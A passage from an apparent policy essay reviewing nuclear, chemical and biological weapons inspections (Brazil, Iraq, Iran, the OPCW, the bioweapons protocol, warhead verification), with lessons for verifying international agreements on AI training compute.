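Brazil said its centrifuges used two magnetic bearings where others used one, and that this gave them a commercial advantage. Its behaviour partly fits that explanation. It let inspectors weigh and sample the uranium, and the secrecy it apparently secured in the end covered the bearings. But critics said that Urenco, the European enrichment company, had tried a similar design and dropped it as inefficient. Brazil also did not plan to export enriched uranium until 2015, so it had few customers to lose in the short run.

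Palmer and Milhollin thought Brazil was more likely hiding where the design came from. In 1996 Brazil had arrested Karl-Heinz Schaab, a German engineer from a firm that developed centrifuges for Urenco. Germany wanted to prosecute Schaab for selling centrifuge blueprints to Iraq, and the trade press reported evidence that Schaab and other experts had helped Brazil too. An inspector who knew Urenco's machines might recognise a copy. Squassoni and Fite also mention persistent rumours of a Pakistani design. Brazil's science minister insisted the technology was "100 percent Brazilian".

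Another suspicion was that the panels concealed the plant's capacity. An expert who knew the machines' dimensions could estimate their output, and hiding uranium feed from an inspector who knew the output would be harder. This was a reasonable worry because Brazil's armed forces had run a secret nuclear programme from 1979, and in 1990 the president closed a shaft that the air force had prepared for a nuclear test. But this history concerned an earlier government, and Palmer and Milhollin themselves saw little evidence that Brazil still wanted a bomb.

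The evidence does not show which explanation is correct, partly because more than one could be true. A machine built from stolen blueprints and then improved would contain both evidence of the theft and secrets worth keeping from competitors. Hiding the machine's origin might also protect a supplier or avoid embarrassment, even if there were no weapons programme to conceal. Brazil's willingness to redesign the casings slightly favours the bearing explanation because it suggests that inspectors could see the rest of the machine, but a new casing could also hide a copied design.

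### The Additional Protocol and submarine fuel

Brazil was also refusing to adopt the Additional Protocol, which allows short-notice visits. In October 2004 its foreign minister, Celso Amorim, said Brazil would delay signing because it did not want to reveal its technological advances yet, according to Agência Brasil's *Amorim* (2004). Secrecy only partly explains the refusal, because managed access would have let Brazil protect commercial secrets. Another Brazilian diplomat argued that an open democracy with a good record did not need the extra checks. In its 2008 defence strategy, Brazil added that it would accept no further restrictions until the nuclear powers had made progress on disarmament. Brazil still had no Additional Protocol in 2025.

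The refusal matters more because the panels shield the centrifuges from view. Brazil mines its own uranium, which could supply hidden feed. With the protocol in force, the IAEA could look for the missing material at mines and uranium stores without needing to see a centrifuge. A state that shields its centrifuges and also declines these visits denies inspectors both ways of checking for hidden feed.

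Brazil's plan for a nuclear-powered submarine raises a harder version of the problem. The safeguards agreement that Brazil, Argentina, ABACC and the IAEA signed in 1991 allows special procedures for uranium used in submarines. Brazil must keep the IAEA informed of the total quantity and composition of the uranium, but the procedures can't require classified knowledge of the submarine. Brazil and the IAEA began talks on these procedures in 2022 and were still negotiating in 2025.

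At Resende, inspectors can weigh uranium as it enters and leaves the plant. Submarine fuel, however, may stay inside a sealed military reactor for years, on a vessel whose location is secret, and normal inspections resume only when the fuel returns to civilian use. A missing kilogram might go unnoticed for most of that time. The risk also depends on how highly the fuel is enriched. Squassoni and Fite report that Brazilian naval officials no longer thought submarines needed weapons-grade uranium, but they warn that even a plant enriching uranium to 20 per cent would need much more intrusive inspection than Resende.

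### From a cooperative state to a rival

ABACC and the IAEA still inspect the two countries' plants together. Their joint inspections in 2024 included unannounced and short-notice random visits, and 80 surveillance cameras were in place, 47 of them ABACC's own, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025). Inspectors have worked with a partly shielded enrichment programme for two decades, which is good evidence that inspections can continue despite shielding. It doesn't show that nobody cheated behind the panels, because an inspector who missed a hidden pipe would also report a clean result.

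Several features of the case made agreement easier. Brazil needed the IAEA's approval before it could put uranium into the plant, so any delay in reaching agreement also delayed enrichment. ABACC gave inspectors from Argentina, Brazil's former rival, regular access to Brazilian sites. The United States publicly vouched for Brazil's peaceful intentions, and Brazil's constitution bans nuclear weapons. Palmer and Milhollin warned that Iran could demand the same treatment, since the Non-Proliferation Treaty gave no legal ground for refusing it. A Verifier that accepts panels from a government it trusts may find it hard to insist on seeing everything in other countries.

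No one can weigh computation as it enters and leaves a data centre, either. The nearest equivalent is to compare power readings with declared jobs, as Baker and colleagues propose, but this is vulnerable to the same trick as the checks at Resende. In the running example, a Prover whose chips achieved 40 per cent of their peak speed could claim 30 per cent, report 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations and owe no declaration. To catch this, the Verifier would have to measure how fast the job really runs, for example by re-running part of it on similar chips. That is easier with chips whose performance is public than with secret centrifuges, but a state that made its own chips might want to hide them too.

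## Cases of inspection used or suspected as espionage: Iraq and Iran

Iraq had good reason to think inspectors were working for an enemy, whereas Brazil had little when it hid its centrifuges from them. In the 1990s, American intelligence agencies used UN weapons inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's security forces while the US government was trying to overthrow Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein. Iran has also accused the IAEA of helping its enemies, but on much weaker evidence.

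After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council set up the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles, while the IAEA handled nuclear work. Inspectors could go anywhere at any time, read any document and question anyone, and severe economic sanctions would remain until they were satisfied. UNSCOM relied heavily on experts and equipment lent by governments.

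### What American intelligence collected

In August 1995 Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamil, fled to Jordan and described weapons programmes that Iraq had kept from the inspectors. UNSCOM then began to investigate how Iraq hid such programmes. The investigation led to the Special Security Organization, which concealed weapons work and also guarded Saddam. Anyone who listened to its radios to find weapons would also learn how it protected him.

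In 1996, inspectors began carrying commercial equipment that recorded coded radio traffic, and they delivered the recordings by hand to analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States, according to Lippman and Gellman (1999) in *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*. In 1998, an American device replaced this equipment. It sent its recordings by satellite to the National Security Agency, the main US eavesdropping agency, which relayed some of them to UNSCOM, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in The Irish Times' *UN must \`act firmly' on US spy charges*. Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* reports that the United States gave the parts relevant to disarmament to UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, and its American deputy chairman, Charles Duelfer, and kept the rest.

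UNSCOM had asked for this help. American officials blamed Iraq for the overlap because it had assigned the same people to guard both the weapons and the regime. This explains why the recordings contained other secrets, but not why Washington had to keep them.

UNSCOM apparently knew nothing about another operation. In 1996 American technicians installed equipment to send pictures from UNSCOM's cameras to its Baghdad office. They hid antennas in the equipment to intercept microwave transmissions between Iraqi commanders and their units, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in Springer's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. These were ordinary military communications, unrelated to UNSCOM's task. Vest and Madsen (1999) thought the Special Collection Service, a secret joint unit of the CIA and the National Security Agency, was most likely behind the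 American eavesdropping in Iraq.

### Admissions and denials

The Clinton administration confirmed the radio interception. Lippman and Goshko (1999) reported in *'Spying' by UNSCOM Denied* that it called the intelligence it received a by-product of the inspectors' work and denied conspiring with UNSCOM to overthrow Saddam. Newspapers said that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan had "credible evidence" that Washington had used the intercepts to undermine Saddam, and that the intercepts had helped Washington choose targets for air strikes in December 1998. Unnamed American officials also told the New York Times that spies had worked undercover on inspection teams, according to a passage quoted by the media watchdog FAIR.

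The account of the hidden antennas is less certain. A White House spokesman acknowledged that the United States had gathered intelligence but would not say whether it had hidden this from UNSCOM, according to CBS News' *Did US Inspectors Spy On Iraq?*. Annan, Butler and Butler's predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, denied knowing about the antennas.

Much of this evidence comes from anonymous officials. Scott Ritter, a former chief inspector, said publicly that the CIA had worked closely with UNSCOM as early as 1992, but he had become a fierce critic of American policy by the time he spoke. In January 1999 the Security Council set up a review panel, which it asked to advise on restarting monitoring, not to investigate the spying allegations. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA.

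### Why Iraq stopped cooperating

Iraq halted inspections in August 1998, five months before the main newspaper reports, so the reports can't have caused the break. But by early 1998 Iraq already knew that UNSCOM was cooperating with Israeli intelligence. Its agents had listened to the inspectors' supposedly secure telephone calls and obtained copies of their faxes.

In 2003, American forces captured recordings of Saddam's private meetings. In some of them, officials discuss whether granting the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Coe and Vaynman, who use Iraq to test their theory, note that almost all the visits Iraq obstructed were to sensitive places such as presidential palaces and the Special Security Organization's premises. The CIA had reportedly used some inspection visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

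In *Sanctions with Inspectors*, Pauly (2025) draws on the same captured records but puts more weight on the sanctions. As early as August 1991, Saddam complained that he had surrendered the missiles and other weapons and received "not even a piece of bread" in return. In 1997 the US secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said that the sanctions should not end merely because Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. Saddam told advisers that Iraq could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them. Pauly accepts that fear for the regime also mattered, especially after Congress made Saddam's removal official American policy in 1998.

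These explanations are compatible. Fear of spying explains which sites Iraq closed to inspectors first, since a government that objected only to sanctions would have had no special reason to protect the palaces. Iraq eventually closed every site because it had received no reward for cooperating.

There are other explanations. Duelfer, who later led the American search for weapons in Iraq, reported in 2004 that Saddam feared inspections would expose Iraq's weakness to Iran. Saddam compared inspections to a blow to the wrist that disables the whole arm. Pauly found no new evidence that Iraq was bluffing to deter Iran. Duelfer's account also depends partly on what officials said in captivity, when they had reason to make their past decisions sound sensible. *Cheater's Dilemma* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2020) emphasises disorder inside the Iraqi state, where officials were afraid to disclose anything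 that might anger Saddam, even with permission.

Whatever the main cause of the obstruction, senior American officials took it as a sign that Iraq still had banned weapons, which it did not, and the United States invaded in 2003.

### New rules for UNSCOM's successor

The review panel's report, Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, proposed several changes:

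- **Staff.** The UN should employ inspectors directly wherever possible and limit its use of experts whom governments lend free of charge. Every employee should sign an enforceable agreement.
- **Equipment.** The inspectorate should set specifications for its monitoring devices, buy them independently and have qualified people maintain them.
- **Intelligence.** Information should flow "one-way only", from governments to inspectors, although the two could talk to clarify a tip.
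- **Records.** Clear rules should govern who receives, stores and sees sensitive information.
- **Analysis.** The inspectorate should do more of its own scientific analysis and draw its own conclusions from satellite images.

The last proposal addresses UNSCOM's inability to decode and interpret the recordings by itself, which is why they went to three foreign governments. Keiger (2006) compares UNSCOM with the Allied commission that inspected Germany in the 1920s and finds that neither had enough intelligence capability of its own. This helped Germany and Iraq defy inspections and question the inspectors' impartiality.

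The one-way rule is harder to follow than it sounds, because even asking an intelligence agency about a site reveals that the site looks suspicious.

In December 1999 the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC). It made the new inspectors international civil servants, whom the UN Charter forbids from taking instructions from any government. But Iraq didn't admit them until November 2002, four months before the invasion. Their leader, Hans Blix, recalled an "almost frantic" Iraqi effort to find evidence for them. An American army was gathering nearby at the time, so this effort doesn't show that the new staffing rules had won Iraq's trust.

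### Iran's accusations

Iranian officials have suspected the IAEA for years. In September 2012 Fereydoon Abbasi, then head of Iran's nuclear organisation, told the agency's annual conference that saboteurs had blown up power lines serving the underground enrichment plant at Fordow. Inspectors had asked the next morning to make an unannounced visit. Abbasi suggested that "terrorists and saboteurs" might have infiltrated the agency. In June 2025 Iranian state media published documents that they said had been captured from Israel and showed that the IAEA had given Israel the names of Iranian scientists. Nobody outside Iran appears to have authenticated them.

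Iran also complained that a critical IAEA report had given Israel a pretext to attack. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, replied that the agency had found no proof of a systematic effort to build a bomb, and that its report was no basis for military action. Grossi in turn complained that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents some years earlier.

The public record shows that Iran's enemies could have learned the names in other ways. A Security Council sanctions resolution listed Abbasi and another leading scientist, Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, in 2007. Abbasi survived a car bombing in 2010, attackers assassinated Fakhrizadeh in 2020, and Israel killed Abbasi in June 2025. Israel also stole a large part of Iran's nuclear archive from a Tehran warehouse in 2018. Western leaders had announced the existence of one of the sites, Fordow, in 2009.

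None of this clears the agency completely. Inspectors know things that sanctions lists don't contain, such as the layout of a hall or which engineer runs it. But an attack on a site inspectors had visited is poor evidence of a leak when the attacker had so many other sources.

### From the June 2025 strikes to November 2026

Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Earlier that month, Iran had told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors were due to visit it on the day the strikes began. They had to cancel the visit and have never been inside the plant.

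In July 2025 Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA, citing security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the strikes, according to Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026). The two sides agreed in Cairo that September on steps towards resuming inspections, but Iran declared the deal over in November, after the IAEA's board passed a resolution against the country.

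A year later the bombed sites were still closed to inspectors, and the IAEA could not say what had become of Iran's stock of near weapons-grade uranium. Inspectors did visit the Bushehr power plant from 12 to 15 September 2026, according to *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (Liechtenstein, 2026). Iran told the agency that talks on inspections could not resume while the US president was threatening further attacks, but promised to meet its obligations once conditions allowed. The IAEA suggested "technical and gradual measures" and said it could return at short notice.

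Murphy (2026) reported in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that at the board's meeting on 19 November, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling". According to Press TV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), Iran's ambassador, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the disruption confused cause and effect.

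Iran's fear would make sense even if every inspector were honest. An inspector who located the missing uranium would have to report it, and the report would go to member states, including the United States. Secrecy would also help a government that wanted to keep the uranium for a bomb, which is why the agency calls the lack of information a proliferation concern.

Iran has also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme, and asked the IAEA to keep the information it holds from being "disclosed, misused or exploited". The reward would seriously tempt an inspector, since the full $20 million is about 150 years' pay even at the top salary that Andersson Sundén and colleagues give for international inspectors. The agency's confidentiality is already imperfect, because the Associated Press and Reuters both saw the confidential report that contained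 Iran's request.

### Which safeguard addresses which harm

These cases involve three different harms, and a rule that prevents one may do nothing about the others.

| Harm | Example | Safeguards | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spies among the inspectors, or bugs in their equipment | Antennas in UNSCOM's camera equipment | Staff employed by the UN; vetoes over inspectors; equipment the Prover can examine | A government can recruit an inspector after the checks |
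| Honest inspectors' findings passed to states | Radio recordings sent abroad for analysis | Bans on sharing; in-house analysis; reports limited to conclusions | Member states want evidence before they act on a violation |
| Data stolen from the inspectorate | Iraq's interception of inspectors' calls and faxes | Compartmented data, so that each employee sees only what the task requires; secure communications; keeping less | Somebody must still hold the most sensitive files |

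The Prover committed most of the known thefts from inspectorates, to find out what the inspectors knew. A rival's spies would have at least as much reason to steal from an inspectorate. An AI inspectorate that collected training logs from several developers would hold more valuable know-how than any single developer. It could reduce the risk by leaving the logs with the Prover and keeping only cryptographic commitments to them.

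Nationality vetoes are the easiest safeguard to abuse. IAEA agreements let a state object to individual inspectors, and in September 2023 Iran withdrew its approval of several, about a third of the agency's most experienced team for the country. Iraq tried to exclude UNSCOM's Americans in 1997, and the IAEA suspended its own work there in response. A veto would have kept American technicians away from UNSCOM's cameras, but nationality does not reliably indicate loyalty, and the experts a Prover most wants to exclude may be the ones most likely to catch it cheating. A treaty could give each side a fixed number of refusals a year, so that it could block a suspected spy but not a whole team.

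Coe and Vaynman point out that an independent inspectorate could in principle avoid the conflict between openness and security by telling states only whether the Prover had complied. Both sides would have to trust it to keep everything else secret. In 1999, Annan, Butler and Ekéus worried that the reports of spying would damage such trust in future agreements.

### How often inspectors spy

Iraq shows that a government can use an international inspection for its own purposes, even without the inspectorate's knowledge, but not how often this happens. The public learned about UNSCOM because officials talked and a chief inspector quarrelled with Washington, and historians learned how Iraq reacted because an invading army captured Saddam's tapes. An operation that stayed secret would have left none of this evidence. For example, one known case in 100 missions could mean that 1 per cent were misused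 if every case came to light, or 20 per cent if only one in 20 did.

Counting accusations would not show how often inspectors spy, because a government that wants inspectors out has a reason to call them spies whether or not it believes they are. UNSCOM was also an unusual case, since it was imposing disarmament on Iraq after its defeat, and its most powerful supporter, the United States, wanted to remove the Iraqi government. An AI agreement between the United States and China would give each side the power to retaliate, which might discourage spying, but the secrets would be worth far more than Iraq's. Neither government could sensibly rely on a guess about how many inspectors are honest, so each would have to limit what information a dishonest inspector could take.

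## Trial inspections and industry secrets: chemical and biological weapons

International inspectors have visited commercial chemical plants since 1997, when the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect. The convention bans chemical weapons, and it covers private industry because many of the ingredients for these weapons are also used to make paints, plastics and medicines. Governments spent years negotiating a similar scheme for drug and biotechnology companies, but the United States rejected it in 2001. These two efforts are the closest precedents for inspecting private AI developers.

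### How the convention protects a company's secrets

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carries out the inspections. The convention puts chemicals of concern on three lists, called schedules, and also covers some plants that make none of them but could. Inspectors give plants that make Schedule 2 chemicals 48 hours' notice and can stay for up to 96 hours. For plants that make Schedule 3 or unlisted chemicals, they give 120 hours' notice and can stay for up to 24 hours. None of these sites has to accept more than two routine inspections a year, according to *The Chemical Weapons Convention* (1993), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment.

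The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information* lets the organisation require only the minimum information it needs to do its job. OPCW (1997) added a policy that grades secrets from "restricted" to "highly protected". Inspectors must keep what they learn confidential even after they leave the organisation.

Most of the practical protection comes from what a company can do at its own site:

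- It can negotiate a facility agreement, which settles in advance where inspectors may go, which records they may read and where they may take samples. These agreements are standard for Schedule 2 plants and optional for less sensitive ones.
- It can use managed access, much as in nuclear inspections, by shrouding a machine or covering a gauge with tape, provided it satisfies the inspectors in some other way.
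- It can ask inspectors to analyse samples on site and report only whether they contain a chemical that the treaty controls.

A full analysis of residue from a valve might reveal other products that the company makes with the same equipment. To prevent this, the inspectors' instruments can compare a sample with a library of controlled chemicals and display only the matches.

The convention gives a company much less help after a leak. The OPCW's head can waive an inspector's legal immunity for a serious breach, but the organisation isn't liable for what its staff disclose. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that the first sign of a theft is often a competitor selling a similar product more cheaply, and by then it may be impossible to prove where the idea came from.

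### What the trial inspections found

Negotiators tested many of these methods before they finished the treaty. *Implementation of a Treaty Banning Chemical Weapons* (Ross, Sams and Wright, 1991) reviewed more than 40 trial inspections that governments had held at military and commercial sites.

A minister told Parliament that Britain wanted to know whether it could prove its compliance and still protect national security at sensitive sites (Hansard, 1990). Britain held four trials at military sites using random selective access, in which inspectors see only a sample of the places they ask for. It concluded that this could work even where it stored nuclear weapons (Greco, 1991, *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*). It later tried similar inspections at civilian chemical plants, and held two jointly with Germany.

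East Germany proposed inspecting in stages, each more intrusive than the last, with inspectors going further only if they still had doubts. Its *Report on the trial challenge inspection in a chemical industry plant* (1990) describes a trial, and the United States tested the same idea in two trials of its own.

The best evidence on leakage comes from one of these American trials, at a Monsanto pesticide plant in Luling, Louisiana. The team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who did not know the plant and whose task was to collect as many trade secrets as possible. After two and a half days of looking at equipment and reading plant records, the engineer had worked out enough about the process to save a competitor significant time and money. The Office of Technology Assessment thinks this may be a worst case, because the engineer had no inspection duties and was supervised less than the rest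 of the team. A real spy would have less freedom but might be better prepared, since an intelligence service could supply a list of questions.

The Luling trial also explored a less intrusive way to detect cheating. Chemists chose three substances used at the plant and tested whether soil, water and air samples could show what a building was making, and from how far away, according to *Environmental sampling and analysis in support of NTI-3*. If samples taken outside were good enough, inspectors would have less need to see the instrument panels, which can reveal the temperature and pressure of a process.

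The trials are better evidence about procedures than about hostile inspectors. Ross and colleagues note that each trial involved only citizens of the country running it. A British inspector at a British weapons store had little reason to steal anything and would have had trouble selling it. Around the same time, Soviet delegations visited two commercial plants in the United States, owned by DuPont and Akzo, but both governments had arranged those visits in advance.

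### Why the chemical industry wanted the treaty

American chemical companies once lobbied against arms control, and some helped persuade the Senate not to ratify the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which banned the use of chemical weapons. They changed their minds after the Vietnam War, when public anger over napalm and the herbicide Agent Orange damaged their reputation.

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members owned more than 90 per cent of American production capacity, began supporting a ban on chemical weapons in 1978. The Office of Technology Assessment gives three reasons: the companies no longer made them and so had no business to lose, opposing a ban would have looked terrible, and the companies expected a treaty anyway and wanted to help write it. They met the negotiators regularly in Geneva and shaped the rules for inspecting commercial plants.

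Trade restrictions probably helped too. The convention limits sales of some chemicals to countries outside it, so American exporters would have lost customers if the United States had stayed out.

In 1991 the industry even asked for broader inspections than governments were planning. It suggested random visits to any plant able to make chemical weapons or their ingredients, which would spread the burden across more companies and countries. The US government liked the idea at first, but then worried about exposing sensitive military sites that stored or produced controlled chemicals, and helped narrow the proposal. The Office of Technology Assessment says that American negotiators often talked about protecting industry, but that military and intelligence secrets caused them much more trouble. Outsiders to a negotiation over AI should therefore be cautious when a government says it is refusing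 inspections to protect its companies' secrets.

The companies still worried about espionage. In a 1992 survey, eight of the 11 chemical companies that replied reported a total of 21 incidents in which someone had tried to steal their secrets, and six of these had cost them $86 million in total. Eleven companies are too few to represent an industry, and victims were probably more likely to reply. But current or former employees took part in 37 per cent of the incidents, which supports the Office of Technology Assessment's view that a thief would usually find it easier to bribe an employee than to infiltrate an inspection team. The office expected inspections to increase the risk only marginally.

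### The limits that Congress added

The Senate approved the convention in April 1997 with a list of conditions, and Congress passed a law to implement it in 1998. Three of the limits they place on inspectors go beyond those in the convention.

The first concerns samples. The president certified, in a document printed by the U.S. Congress, that no sample inspectors collect in the United States may go to a laboratory abroad. If inspectors found something suspicious, laboratories on American soil would have to analyse the evidence against the United States.

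The U.S. Code also lets the president refuse any inspection that may threaten national security. This affects challenge inspections most, because the treaty lets a member state demand one at any site in another member state, declared or not, and gives the accused state no right to refuse.

Finally, the U.S. president can reject an individual inspector as a risk to the country's "national security or economic well-being", and no court can review the decision (U.S. Code). The treaty already lets states reject inspectors, but the American law explicitly includes commercial risk as a reason.

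Plant owners also have some protection. A facility agreement can't take away their right to withhold consent to an inspection, but a judge must promptly issue a warrant if the government shows that the request meets the legal conditions.

The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention* explains that the provisions for refusing challenge inspections and keeping samples in the country were meant to protect national security and commercial information. Supporters of the convention objected that refusing a challenge inspection violates one of the convention's basic premises, that keeping samples in the country undermines confidence in the results, and that other countries could copy both rules. The objection about samples seems particularly strong, because on-site analysis was already a way to protect trade secrets without keeping foreign laboratories out altogether.

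### The record since 1997

By September 2019 the OPCW had carried out 4,007 industry inspections in more than 80 countries, according to the United Nations. The total is now probably around 5,000. The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports 200 inspections in 39 countries in 2025. The OPCW planned 210 for 2026 but warned that rising costs and worsening security might prevent some of them.

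No inspector is publicly known to have passed a company's trade secrets to a competitor. That is encouraging after so many visits, but a company that lost a secret this way might never find out, or might keep the loss private.

The best-known breach came in 2019, when someone leaked an internal engineering assessment of an alleged chemical attack in Douma, Syria. The OPCW's investigators later concluded that two former inspectors had broken their duty of confidentiality. The leak fed a political dispute about the attack and had nothing to do with industry, but it showed that people sometimes break secrecy agreements when they think they have a good reason.

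Outsiders have also tried to steal the OPCW's information. In 2018 the Netherlands expelled four Russian military intelligence officers after catching them trying to break into the organisation's wireless network from a car parked nearby. The OPCW says it blocked more than 17,000 potentially malicious emails between October 2025 and March 2026, along with an advanced attack that could have reached confidential files.

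Challenge inspections have been held only as practice. The rules allow 12 hours' notice and up to 84 hours on site, according to the *CWC inspection guide* (2001), which a British agency wrote for companies. No state had received a real one when the guide appeared, and no state is publicly known to have requested one since. As with the IAEA's special inspections, requesting one amounts to accusing another state. The requesting state will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing, and may be challenged in return.

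This leaves a serious gap, because routine inspections cover only declared sites. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a chemical arsenal, but the OPCW now believes the former government hid part of its programme and that more than 100 places may have been involved. In January 2026 inspectors went to a Syrian military base to examine 75 undeclared gas cylinders they had known about since August. Syrian officials told them the cylinders had gone to a scrapyard in December. This happened even though the new Syrian government was cooperating, so a hostile one could presumably keep more from inspectors.

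### The protocol for biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then ran an enormous secret weapons programme. From 1995 the convention's members negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, accept occasional visits to check the declarations, and admit investigators if another member accused them of cheating.

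American drug companies disliked the visits. According to the Office of Technology Assessment, a new drug that reached the market in the 1980s had taken an average of 12 years and $194 million to develop. Much of a biological product's value may lie in the strain of microbe or cell that makes it, and a few cells on a swab can be enough to grow that strain elsewhere. Companies also feared that visitors would contaminate sterile areas, or that a visit from weapons inspectors would look like an accusation. Their main trade association opposed routine visits and wanted inspectors to come only when there was evidence of a violation.

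Several governments held trial visits to see whether these fears were justified. Canada and the Netherlands held one at a large vaccine plant in the early 1990s, and Britain and Brazil held another in 1996. The reports generally found that hosts could protect commercial secrets by controlling what visitors saw, a practice called managed access. Supporters of the protocol, including scientists at the Federation of American Scientists, therefore argued that managed access would have been enough to protect companies. Drug companies already admitted government safety inspectors, and the draft let the host of a routine visit decide how much access to give.

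These supporters had a good case on trade secrets. But the biological trials, like the chemical ones, mostly involved friendly governments, and a visit that the host controls so tightly may not reveal much about cheating either. The same steel vessel can be used to make a vaccine or a weapon, and a competent crew can sterilise it before inspectors arrive.

In July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other members that the United States could not support the draft, even with changes. He said it would not improve the ability to verify compliance and would put national security and business information at risk. That September, newspapers reported that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, including one that built a small germ factory from equipment anyone could buy. The government presumably wanted to protect these projects as well as drug companies'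 information.

Doubts about detection probably did more than commercial secrecy to defeat the protocol in 2001. If trade secrets had been the main obstacle, the United States could have asked for stronger protection, but it rejected the whole approach. Secrecy still contributed indirectly, because American negotiators had spent years weakening the visits to protect companies and biodefence laboratories, and each concession made the protocol less likely to catch violators. Coe and Vaynman describe this trade-off between detection and secrecy, which was unusually severe here because visits mild enough for the industry would have detected little, while any that could detect much would have exposed more than the United States would accept.

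### What a brief look would reveal

AI resembles the chemical industry in some ways and the drug industry in others.

| | Chemicals | Drugs and biotechnology | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| What a walk through the site reveals | Equipment and process conditions, on pipes and gauges | Equipment and the scale of production | The number and layout of chips |
| A small thing worth stealing | The temperature and timing of a reaction | A few cells of a production strain | A paragraph about a training method |
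| Evidence that remains after cheating | Residues in pipes and soil | Sometimes traces, often very little | None, unless something recorded the work |

An inspector would learn less from walking past racks of chips than the engineer at Luling did, but might learn more from reading a training log.

The convention's best protection for samples also depends on a chemist's ability to search for a known molecule and ignore everything else. AI verification lacks an equivalent, because no instrument can yet measure the total computation used in a training run without revealing anything else.

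AI inspections would also involve far fewer companies than chemical inspections do. About 5,000 chemical plants worldwide are subject to inspection, so at 200 visits a year, inspectors would visit the average plant once every 25 years. Only a handful of companies train the largest AI models, and an inspectorate would probably have to visit all of them every year. The same few inspectors could then compare the secrets of every leading developer.

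*Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons for AI from agreements on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on export controls. It emphasises strong verification, incentives to take part, and ways to manage the tension between openness and security. Incentives mattered in the chemical industry, where companies accepted inspectors partly because they had helped write the rules and no longer sold the banned product. AI developers could also help write the rules, but a limit on large training runs would restrict their main business.

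## Laboratory experiments: confirming a warhead without revealing its design

The United States and Russia cut their arsenals from more than 60,000 nuclear weapons in the Cold War to about 16,000 by 2013 without checking what was inside the warheads, according to Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013). Inspectors counted the missiles, silos and submarines that carried the warheads. Under an agreement covering warheads in storage or on their way to be dismantled, inspectors would need to check the objects themselves, because a state could hand over dummies and keep the real warheads.

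Inspectors can check an object by measuring its radiation, but the measurements can reveal its design. Gamma-ray energies show which forms of plutonium are present, and neutrons help show how much there is. Shea (2001) recounts in *Report on the Trilateral Initiative* that American, Russian and IAEA experts considered every possible method and found that each could reveal weapon secrets if inspectors saw the raw data. The Non-Proliferation Treaty also forbids nuclear powers to help other states build a bomb, so they couldn't lawfully give the data to international inspectors.

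### Attributes and templates

Physicists have tried two approaches. In the attribute method, the two sides agree on a few properties that a warhead should have, such as containing more than a certain mass of plutonium, and check the object for them. In the template method, they compare the object with a warhead that both already accept as genuine.

Attribute checks are easier to agree on than template comparisons, but they are also easier to cheat, because a state that knows the thresholds can build a fake that meets them. Template comparisons are harder to cheat but require a real warhead as the reference. The best candidate is probably one that inspectors pick at random from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with dummies, but inspectors then have to keep track of it.

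Both methods have usually relied on an information barrier, a device that measures something secret and shows the inspector only a yes or no. The detector and a computer sit inside a sealed enclosure. The computer compares the reading with the agreed standard and turns on a green or red light outside.

### The Trilateral Initiative

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked out how the agency could monitor surplus weapons plutonium, including pieces still in their secret shapes. Shea, who ran the IAEA's side, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that the parties decided not to try to prove that an item was a warhead or part of one, because this would have raised far greater security concerns. They settled for checking whether a container held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether its mass exceeded an agreed threshold.

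The parties were close to a model agreement by November 2001, but the new Bush and Putin administrations were less interested. As Shea later put it, they decided to "call it a success, and walk away".

Scientists from both countries kept working on the equipment. In June 2009 a Russian weapons laboratory at Sarov demonstrated a device called AVNG to American observers (Kondratov, Livke and colleagues, *AVNG System Demonstration*, 2010). The device counted plutonium as weapons-grade if it contained less than one part plutonium-240 to ten parts plutonium-239, and its mass threshold was 2 kilograms. The table shows which lights should come on for three of the test samples.

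| Sample | Plutonium-240 per part of plutonium-239 | Contains plutonium? | Weapons-grade? | Over 2 kg? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg | 0.07 | Green | Green | Red |
| 3.5 kg | 0.07 | Green | Green | Green |
| 1 kg | 0.25 | Green | Red | Red |

AVNG classified all of these correctly, along with a decoy that gave off neutrons and gamma rays but contained no plutonium. It also shut down as designed when the operators opened a door or cut the power. The laboratory had made a fourth sample that lay exactly on both thresholds, where errors are most likely, but Kondratov and colleagues list no measurement of it.

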